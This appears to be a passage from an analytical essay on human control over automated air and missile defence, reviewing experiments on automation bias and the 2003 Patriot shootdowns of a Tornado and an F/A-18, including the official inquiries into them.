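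The calculation is generous. It assumes that the radar detects the missile the instant it clears the horizon, although waves and weather can delay detection, and it allows only one shot. If the crew wants time to assess the first shot for 5 seconds and fire again, with the second interception at 5 kilometres, the time for people falls to about 44 seconds against the slower missile. Against the faster one, the defence is about 15 seconds short even with no time for human decisions, so the crew must either rely on one shot or launch two interceptors together.

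A raid reduces the time further. If five missiles appear together and one officer considers them in turn, the officer has about 12 seconds for each slow missile and less than 2 for each fast one. Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that a large ballistic missile raid may require a high level of automation. He also warns that operators who trust the automation too little can prevent it from acting when it must.

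The figures of 59 and 9 seconds also depend on launching at the last possible moment. In semi-automatic mode, the crew can use all that time before approving. In automatic mode, the system may fire as soon as the track is good enough, and the crew then has a veto only while it can still abort the interceptor. Against the 900 m/s missile, the interceptor would launch when the target was about 19 kilometres away and meet it 11 seconds later. If the crew could not abort the interceptor, it would have no veto after launch, and it would have one before launch only if the system gave a warning. A designer could add a delay before launch, but each second of delay would bring the interception closer to the ship.

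Earlier detection helps much more than faster reactions. If an aircraft sends the ship a usable track when the 900 m/s missile is still 60 kilometres away, the time available to people rises from 9 seconds to about 45, under the same assumptions.

### A quick approval and a considered rule

The usual categories rank control by consent above control by exception, but they don't measure how well anyone has thought about the decision. In one hypothetical case, a soldier at a semi-automatic system approves every prompt in two seconds. In another, a ship's captain spends an hour studying air routes, flight schedules and intelligence reports, then activates an automatic rule for 40 minutes. The rule covers only objects flying towards the ship from one direction, faster than 600 metres a second and below 50 metres. On the ten-level scale the soldier is at level 5 and the captain at level 6, so the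 soldier appears to have more control.

The soldier controls whether each shot happens and could refuse one because of a radio call that came a moment ago. Two seconds may be enough time to decide if the soldier had been following the track for three minutes before the prompt appeared. But if the soldier would approve any prompt regardless of the evidence, the approvals do not affect which targets the system engages and only delay each shot by two seconds. If 100 prompts include three friendly aircraft and the soldier approves them all, the three aircraft are lost as they would have been in automatic mode, except that a person approved each shot. Hawley makes the more general point that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

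A soldier who approves 100 out of 100 prompts to fire may be approving them without checking, or may have checked each one and found it correct. To tell which, an examiner would have to insert some wrong prompts in an exercise and see whether the soldier rejects them.

The captain decides what class of objects the weapon will fire at. Bode and Watts write that people who use existing weapons with autonomous functions determine where, when and for how long the weapons operate and against what types of target. The captain has settled all four, with time to consult others and change the rule. The rule excludes airliners, since none flies at 600 metres a second. But the captain has made no decision about any particular object, and a friendly missile that crosses the area in the thirtieth minute will meet the rule if it flies towards the ship. To save it, somebody on watch would have to recognise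 it and intervene, with perhaps 9 seconds to do so if it flies at 900 metres a second.

The hour of thought helps only as far as it improves the rule. If the captain had spent the same hour and then activated a rule against every approaching aircraft without a friendly IFF reply, the rule would have covered attackers, airliners and damaged friendly jets, and the captain could not have known beforehand which of them would arrive. The narrow rule gives the captain more control because nearly all the objects that meet it are of one kind, and because most of what the captain learned stays true for 40 minutes.

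## Automation bias and how it has been measured

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its performance warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt. Psychologists have been testing how readily people accept wrong advice from a machine since the 1990s.

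A sailor makes an error of omission by overlooking a missile's track because no alert has sounded. An error of commission would be approving a shot at an airliner that the system has labelled hostile, even though the screen shows it climbing along a civil airway. Kahn and colleagues describe a 2016 car crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver, who had been watching a film, was killed.

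Other failings can produce the same wrong decision for different reasons:

| Failing | How it might appear at an air defence console |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | The operator sees that the aircraft is climbing but accepts the label "hostile" anyway |
| Complacency | The system has been right for months, so the operator no longer opens the track's altitude history |
| Loss of vigilance | After hours of empty sky the operator's attention fades, as it would with a plain radar screen |
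| Confirmation bias | The operator expects an attack and notices only the evidence that fits, whether or not the system agrees |
| Unwarranted distrust | After three false alarms the operator dismisses a correct warning |

Complacency is a habit of not checking the machine's output, and it does no harm unless that output is wrong. Confirmation bias can even lead operators to discount the output when it conflicts with what they already believe.

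*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence operators, describes two more problems that develop when people supervise a process instead of running it. Their skills decay, and they lose situational awareness, which is the grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. An operator in this state may follow a wrong prompt even if they have little trust in the machine, because they can no longer form their own judgement.

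### When following the machine is reasonable

Accepting a wrong recommendation does not by itself prove bias. Suppose that an operator and a decision aid each have to call an aircraft friendly or hostile. The operator is right with probability h and the aid with probability a, and their errors are independent. Over all the cases in which they disagree, the aid is right with probability

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

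With invented values of 0.9 for the aid and 0.7 for the operator, this is about 79 per cent. An operator who always defers to this aid will follow every one of its wrong recommendations, yet will be right 90 per cent of the time instead of 70. (For one particular label, the answer also depends on how many of the tracks are hostile.)

An experiment can demonstrate automation bias by showing that people ignored better evidence available to them, or that they did worse with the aid than without it. Counting how often they followed wrong prompts is not enough. The experimenter also decides how often the aid is wrong. In several of the studies below it was wrong about half the time, an error rate no military would knowingly accept, so the percentages from those studies do not estimate how often a Patriot or Aegis crew errs.

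### Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did much of the early work on automation bias. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and made some automated functions fail without warning. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures. The simulator also displayed a false engine-fire message while the other instruments showed a healthy engine, and nearly all the pilots who saw it shut the engine down. Many of them later remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never shown.

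That study had no group flying without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick added one in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students did a simplified flying task, some with an aid that prompted them when something needed attention and some with only the instruments. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3 per cent of them. Students with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong prompts, even though accurate instruments contradicted those prompts.

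The students' results are strong evidence that an aid can make people worse at noticing things, but the students were novices. The pilots are a better stand-in for a trained crew because they had thousands of hours of practice in cross-checking instruments, and most of them still shut down a sound engine. However, a pilot who shuts down a sound engine loses some thrust, and has little reason to wait if there might be a fire. An air defence officer can't take back a shot at a friendly aircraft, and so might look harder before acting.

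The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, applied this research to military command in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), which is mainly a review and an argument. She held that people tend to stop looking for contrary information once a computer offers a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. She therefore advised against high levels of automation in military command, where conditions change and no aid is perfectly reliable. But militaries automate because of time pressure, and her advice is hard to follow when a crew has nine seconds to respond to a missile.

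Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, likewise writes that the tendency to defer grows under the stress typical of warfare, and cites a 2010 review of the psychological research. This is plausible, though it is an extrapolation, because experimenters can impose a deadline or a heavy workload but can't make people believe that a missile is about to kill them.

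### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Most early experiments used small groups and civilian tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scenarios with part of the aircraft obscured and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

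After giving their first answer, most participants received advice and could change their minds. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The experimenters randomly made the advice right or wrong. In some scenarios participants got no advice and had to keep their first answer.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the scenarios with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The differences are modest, and the 16 per cent figure is the least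 certain because few respondents scored near the top of the scale.

The main measure also counted switches of any kind, whether a person corrected a mistake on good advice or abandoned a right answer on bad advice. It therefore measured influence, which is only part of automation bias. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than tossing a coin, and people who are guessing lose little by following advice. Among those who did poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than introduced one rose with AI background, from about half to nearly 70 per cent.

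### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later used the same aircraft task in *What is Human in Judgment?*, one of the few studies to measure automation bias directly in people training for military command. In May 2025 they gave the task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

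To isolate errors of commission, the paper looked only at trials in the easier scenarios, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, and only at advice from the algorithm. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. About half the trials carried correct advice, so this error was impossible in them. For trials with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

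Even those figures probably understate how readily people switched to wrong advice. A participant whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice, so could not switch to it. In practice rounds the public were right 52 per cent of the time and the cadets 77 per cent. If each group did as well in the scenarios as in practice, wrong advice overturned a right answer about 35 per cent of the time among the public and 11 per cent among the cadets. This rough estimate suggests that the gap between the groups is wider than the published rates imply.

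The cause of the gap is much harder to establish. The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample, had more technical education and included a higher proportion of men. They also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become widely known. All of them attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The gap remains after the model adjusts for several of these differences, including practice accuracy and AI background, but the model cannot separate the effect of military training from everything else that distinguishes a West Point cadet. Kahn and colleagues accept that they have not proved training was the cause.

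The cadets also responded more than the public to how the adviser's testing was described. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the one still in testing. Relying on such a description is sensible only if the tests were sound and resembled the conditions of use, which a crew at sea can rarely verify.

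The paper's figures for "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, are probably far too high. It reports aversion in about 44 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45 per cent of the public's. The cadets had 516 trials with algorithmic advice, of which about 258 should have carried correct advice, and the paper counts 229 as aversion. Since cadets could identify most aircraft on their own, the count apparently includes many trials in which they were right from the start and kept their answer.

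People who can do the task themselves and can check the evidence resist most bad advice, which is encouraging for a trained crew under fire. The experiment did not test whether they would keep checking after six months of correct advice. It was a survey that took a median of 12 minutes and earned participants a small amount of course credit. It measured only errors of commission, because participants had to classify every aircraft before the advice arrived and so could not make an error of omission.

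### Drone strikes with no evidence to check

People deferred far more often when they had to rely on a fleeting memory. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments, one with 135 people in a university laboratory and one with 423 people online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

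The robot disagreed at random in half the trials. When it did, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy in these trials fell from about 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. A humanlike appearance made little difference, since online participants still reversed their identification 65 per cent of the time when a machine disagreed through a text box.

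These rates are not directly comparable with the 3.9 and 9.0 per cent from the aircraft task, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement. They are still high compared with the rough estimates of 11 and 35 per cent. The most likely reason is that the symbol had gone, so participants had nothing left to check. Those who reversed had also started out only about 50 per cent confident.

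Participants also had no feedback to show them that the robot was useless. It disagreed with them at random, so in the laboratory it was right in only about 28 per cent of disagreements. Although the robot had told them it could make mistakes, the online group rated its ability at the task well above their own. Somebody who believes an adviser is more accurate has a good reason to follow it, but these participants had no evidence for that belief.

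Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military targeting and that later work should use trained people and more realistic stress. The contrast with the aircraft task is still useful for designing a console. An officer who can see a track's altitude history, its IFF record and the limits it met is in a similar position to the West Point cadets, while an officer who sees only the word "hostile" is closer to the people trying to remember a symbol.

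### An adviser the cadets had worked with for months

Crews normally know their systems well, but most experiments introduce the adviser minutes before the test. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months in command-and-control exercises with an assistant that helped gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

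At the end, the cadets faced a wartime dilemma with five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians, with 6 million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers, with 4 million. They chose once without advice, once after the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and again after it recommended minimising civilian deaths.

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The proportion was almost the same for the robot (49 per cent) and the human (48 per cent). When the assistant reversed its advice, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of them returned to their original choice.

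The dilemma had no right answer, so none of these changes was an error, and the study cannot measure automation bias in the strict sense. It also lacked a group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked to reconsider. The study does show that three months of acquaintance didn't make cadets indifferent to the adviser, and that they responded to a machine much as they did to a person.

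The West Point results were similar, with switching rates of 6.5 per cent for AI and 6.1 per cent for human analysts. In the nine-country survey, an analyst described as extensively tested was more persuasive than an equally tested algorithm. These experiments may therefore largely measure a general willingness to take advice. If so, replacing a machine's recommendation with a colleague's would not remove the problem.

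### When a correct warning is ignored

A crew that distrusts automation may die if it ignores a correct missile warning, and distrust can also lead to other people's deaths. Research and policy nevertheless concentrate on excessive trust. Kahn and colleagues include bias against automation among the causes of harm in their case studies, and in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes misread altitude data that their system had recorded correctly.

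*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* illustrates how distrust can reduce accuracy, in a safer setting. Participants compared pairs of faces with the help of a simulated facial recognition system, and those who viewed the system more favourably performed better with it. Most people did better with its help than without it, but the average participant's interventions tended to make decisions less accurate than the system's own, because the system was better at the task than most participants. A missile defence system may have the same advantage when it calculates an impact point, but not when it infers an aircraft's allegiance.

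A remedy that makes people more sceptical can thus reduce automation bias and still do harm. In an invented example, a system gives 100 warnings of attack, of which 90 are correct and 10 concern friendly aircraft. A crew that obeys them all fires at 10 friendly aircraft. After training in scepticism, it rejects 6 of the wrong warnings and 9 of the correct ones. Its commission error rate falls from 100 to 40 per cent, but nine attackers now get past this layer of the defence. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the attackers would hit and what other defences remain. Reporting only the fall in commission errors would leave out the nine attackers.

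### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training is the usual recommendation. Skitka and colleagues tested it with students in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) and found that teaching them about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, plausibly because people remember their training only when a prompt gives them occasion to. In the same experiment, pairs were no better than people working alone at catching either kind of error. A second person at the console therefore does not necessarily catch the first person's errors, at least among students who have not learnt to divide the work.

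Hawley and colleagues warn of a more basic difficulty in air defence training. In 2005 they thought nobody understood well how to prepare people to supervise an automated system. Lessons on bias will not help an operator who lacks the skill to identify an aircraft independently.

Trainers can also insert false alarms or other faults into exercises. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. The sample was small and the task was not military, but there is related evidence in a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite in their West Point paper. People made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The faults belong in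 exercises, since it would be absurd to make a live system less accurate on purpose. Trainers also need to mix them with enough correct warnings, or the crew may learn that alarms are usually false.

Showing operators how uncertain an aid is ranks among the measures best supported by evidence from skilled operators. McGuirl and Sarter tested it in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its changing confidence in each judgement. The second group had fewer stalls and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

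A single description of the whole system seems to have less effect. In the nine-country survey, describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. Encoded doctrine does not naturally produce a confidence figure, but a display could show how narrowly a track met each condition and whether the system had sent an IFF challenge.

Another approach makes people think before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which such measures, for example a compulsory pause or advice shown only on request, reduced overreliance on an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. An air defence console could similarly prompt the officer for an identification before displaying the computer's. A result about meals may not hold in combat, and the method takes time that an officer facing a fast missile may not have. It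 would fit best where the target is a slow aircraft and misidentification is the greater danger.

Asking officers for reasons after they have received advice is less promising. The cadets with a robot assistant explained their answers each time it advised them, and their explanations changed with the advice. When the robot changed its recommendation, the proportion who argued from total casualties fell from 49 to 22 per cent, and the proportion who argued for protecting civilians rose from 34 to 59 per cent. Across both groups, no more than 8 per cent of responses at either stage openly said that the writer was just following the assistant. Requiring an explanation might make an officer look at the evidence again, but a sensible explanation in the log would be poor proof that the officer had decided independently.

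The evidence on accountability is divided. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on the airline pilots in 1998, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel responsible and to check their instruments.

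## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had to decide whether to believe the labels on their screens, and two wrong labels led to the deaths of three allied airmen. Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board noted that it had no air defence role. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, but they had no general permission to shoot at aircraft. In both shootdowns, the aircraft was labelled as a missile, so the crews applied the rules for missiles.

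### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed both men on board. The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). It summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry that had the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

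The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired.

Those criteria covered the flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. They were very broad because they were meant to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent also met them. The RAF board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

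IFF failed in two ways. The battery could send challenges in Mode 4, the encrypted form, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The RAF board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though having them could have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1 despite the fault.

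The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The lack of a direct link may be why they did not have the Mode 1 codes. It also cut them off from the wider air picture. The RAF board thought that, with that picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not responding.

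According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on fitting Patriot to its operators, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The ministry's figure deserves more weight because it comes from an inquiry into this accident, while Hawley gives the shorter time in passing in a discussion of ballistic missiles. A minute might have been long enough for the crew to call the neighbouring battery. Waiting would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown, since the RAF board judged that the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

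The Ministry of Defence does not name the engagement mode. FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but in the ministry's summary "autonomous" describes a battery working on its own, without full links to its headquarters, rather than one firing automatically. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile and could have delayed firing, which is consistent with a person approving a wrong identification in semi-automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war largely automatic, and Hawley blames both shootdowns on the use of automatic mode. The evidence doesn't prove which mode the crew had selected, but it favours a human decision to launch, because the ministry was describing this engagement while the Board and Hawley were describing Patriot operations more generally.

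The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's IFF transponder. Central Command also concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules. The RAF board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, but it also listed the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the planning of air routes among the causes. The battery hit this Tornado rather than another because its transponder failed, and the other causes made that single fault enough to destroy the aircraft.

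### The F-16

About a day later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 over Najaf, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar. The missile destroyed the radar but hurt nobody, according to Trench Art's newsletter article *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Air Force insisted that the pilot had not known the radar was American, and the Defense Science Board also wrote that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy system. Another F-16 pilot complained that Patriots had been regularly locking on to American aircraft and pointed out that there was now one fewer radar that could target them.

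Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked the F-16. But Patriot has to track friendly aircraft as well as enemy ones, so tracking alone does not show that the battery had labelled the F-16 hostile. The pilot made the clearer error, and Patriot's software did not contribute to it. The incident also shows that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had reason to fear an anti-radiation missile, since one could disable their radar.

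### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, units therefore put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what followed, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The centre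 ordered the launch of two missiles, and Lieutenant Nathan White was killed when his jet was shot down.

Hawley gives a different version of the order. The tactical director at the battalion command post said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

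In other accounts, a person approved the shot. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*, the system's misidentification led an operator to fire two missiles, but the entry is brief and wrongly describes Patriot as a Navy system. Hawley is the better source because he and his colleagues read documents from the boards of inquiry and interviewed people who knew the system. His account also fits Central Command's finding that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, which the news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* mentions without further detail. It may also be compatible with the Washington Post's account, since the order to make the launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire. The Patriot system that shot down the F/A-18 was therefore more likely in automatic mode, though this conclusion rests largely on one expert's account of documents that remain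 classified.

It is also unclear what the batteries were tracking. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the Defense Science Board described the incident the same way. By 2017 he was writing that radar interference had created a false track with no object behind it. On this account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker, found no missile there and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. If so, White's IFF could have worked perfectly without saving him, and tighter criteria for telling aircraft from missiles might not have helped either. The Washington Post mentions no IFF failure and does not say how long the crews had.

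False tracks also appeared on other days. Robert Riggs, a reporter for CBS-11 News (2004) who travelled with a Patriot battery, described operators seeing incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. In his account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, once burst into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot.

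Reports of the same missile from two batteries are strong evidence only if the batteries' errors have separate causes. For example, if each radar showed a false missile in 1 per cent of the minutes it operated, and the errors were independent, both would show one in the same minute only once in 10,000 minutes. That would rise to once in 100 minutes if the same interference always affected both radars. The crews near Karbala treated the second report as confirmation, but if interference did create the track, that report may have added little evidence.

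The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the director had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew even knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

The tighter control ordered after the Tornado shootdown did require a person to act before the system could fire, but that person didn't understand what his order would do. The launchers were on standby and the system was in automatic mode, so ordering the launchers to "ready" caused the system to fire. Semi-automatic mode would have kept the orders to ready and to fire separate, but Hawley considers it too slow for ballistic missiles. Commanders could also have required a separate order to fire, although this would have used some of the few seconds available.

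### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, the Army asked Hawley's team to explain how Patriot units had reached the point where such incidents were almost inevitable. In his 2007 review, Hawley traces the causes to "undisciplined automation", which means automating whatever engineers can and leaving the rest to the operator. Patriot's designers had paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were or whether people could do them.

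Operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the problem and operator training did not include the warnings. The Army's confidence in Patriot after 1991 grew into a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. The RAF board found that training for the crew that shot down the Tornado had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. The US Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" that left little room for judgement. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions at the batteries and battalion command posts, even though automatic engagement was the default.

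Hawley concludes that the operators showed automation bias, but he puts most of the blame on the designers, trainers and commanders who had prepared them to behave this way. His conclusion is persuasive about the organisation but less certain as an explanation of why the Patriot crew fired on the Tornado. The crew saw a missile symbol, an approaching track and no IFF reply, and had only an indirect radio link to anyone with a fuller picture, so they had little evidence against the missile classification. Their clearest mistake was to fire when they might have waited, but the Army had trained them to do that.

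Hawley also had a stake in the matter, since he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper. But he wrote it eleven years before the shootdowns, so his argument was not hindsight. He recalls that a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board put more emphasis on equipment and numbers. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft also shared much less information than planners tended to assume, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

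The Defense Science Board based its view that Patriot's automation suited a different kind of war on the amount of friendly air traffic. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged. At that ratio, a worrying share of even a very reliable classifier's missile labels would be false. If, to use an invented figure, the system labelled 1 in 10,000 friendly sorties as a missile and recognised every real missile, it would produce about four false labels and nine true ones, so nearly a third of the objects labelled as missiles would be friendly aircraft. A crew trained to trust the label would have no reason to expect so many false labels.

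The Defense Science Board and Hawley agree that operators needed more control, but better IFF and data links would have helped the Tornado more than the F/A-18. When the F/A-18 was shot down near Karbala, the batteries were in contact with their command post, and that contact reinforced the error. Shared data helps most when somebody adds independent evidence, such as the planned route of a returning aircraft.

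### Two engagements out of eleven

The abstract of Hawley's 2007 review gives Patriot's fratricide rate as 18 per cent. That is correct for the 11 engagements US Patriot units carried out, nine against ballistic missiles and two that destroyed allied aircraft, but very little can be concluded from it.

If the 11 engagements were independent trials with a constant error rate, the standard exact method would give a 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate of about 2 to 52 per cent. One fewer shootdown would have lowered the observed rate to 10 per cent. Commanders had also changed the launchers' status between the two shootdowns, so the engagements were not repeated trials of the same procedure.

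The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had engaged 90 ballistic missiles and shot down the same two aircraft, the rate would have been about 2 per cent, but pilots would have been in no less danger. A better measure for pilots is two aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. This rate is much lower, but it includes many flights that may never have come within range of a battery. Neither rate is a basis for predicting what would happen in another war with different traffic, crews and software.

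### What the Army changed

The U.S. Army's early changes, listed in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), included satellite radios that gave battalion command posts voice and data links to higher headquarters, and software that was better at identifying and classifying objects and at matching tracks from different sensors. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Either of these modest measures might have alerted the Tornado's crew in time to use the existing procedures for aircraft without IFF.

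The Army then tested a bigger change by adding a Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, to the battalion command post. If the idea worked, the larger team there was to take over firing decisions from the small crew in the battery's shelter.

The results were disappointing at first. Hawley's team observed an operational test of the new software and command arrangements, for which a unit had trained in 2005 and 2006. Simulated fratricides were still far too common, as were conditions that could lead to them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks. However, the unit was poorly trained, so the test could not show how much of the trouble came from the software rather than the crews.

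Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, had proposed that crews first master normal operations and then practise situations in which the automation is wrong. They expected the Army's short training times and job rotation to make this difficult. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and was teaching operators to question the system's classifications. It had also accepted that the system is not always right, which Hawley thought was perhaps the most important change. But it had not made training much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar errors continued in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

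### Protection against ballistic missiles

The main reply to this criticism is that the same automation protects troops. The U.S. Army maintained that Patriot had destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged and had "undoubtedly saved many lives". The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, but agreed that none of the missiles had caused any damage or deaths. A Central Command spokeswoman told Arms Control Today, for its article *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, that crews had also let six Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were predicted to land.

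Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, was less impressed. In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), she pointed out that Iraq fired no Scuds, that the missiles Patriot faced were slower and easier to hit than Scuds, and that Patriot could not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but argued that their short range and the wish to intercept possible chemical warheads at high altitude made them harder to hit than their speed suggested. Estimating how many people the nine interceptions saved would require knowing where each missile would have landed.

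More recently, in June 2025, American and Qatari Patriot batteries defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles without American or Qatari casualties, according to U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). A Qatari general quoted by Janes counted 19 missiles, one of which landed inside the base. He also said the base had been largely empty, so even here the number of lives saved is uncertain.

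This is a good argument for fast automation against ballistic missiles, but it does little to justify the loss of the Tornado. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile. Tighter criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles need not have weakened the defence against ballistic missiles. But a battery whose criteria are too narrow may fail to recognise a real anti-radiation missile and lose its radar, as the battery near Najaf did.

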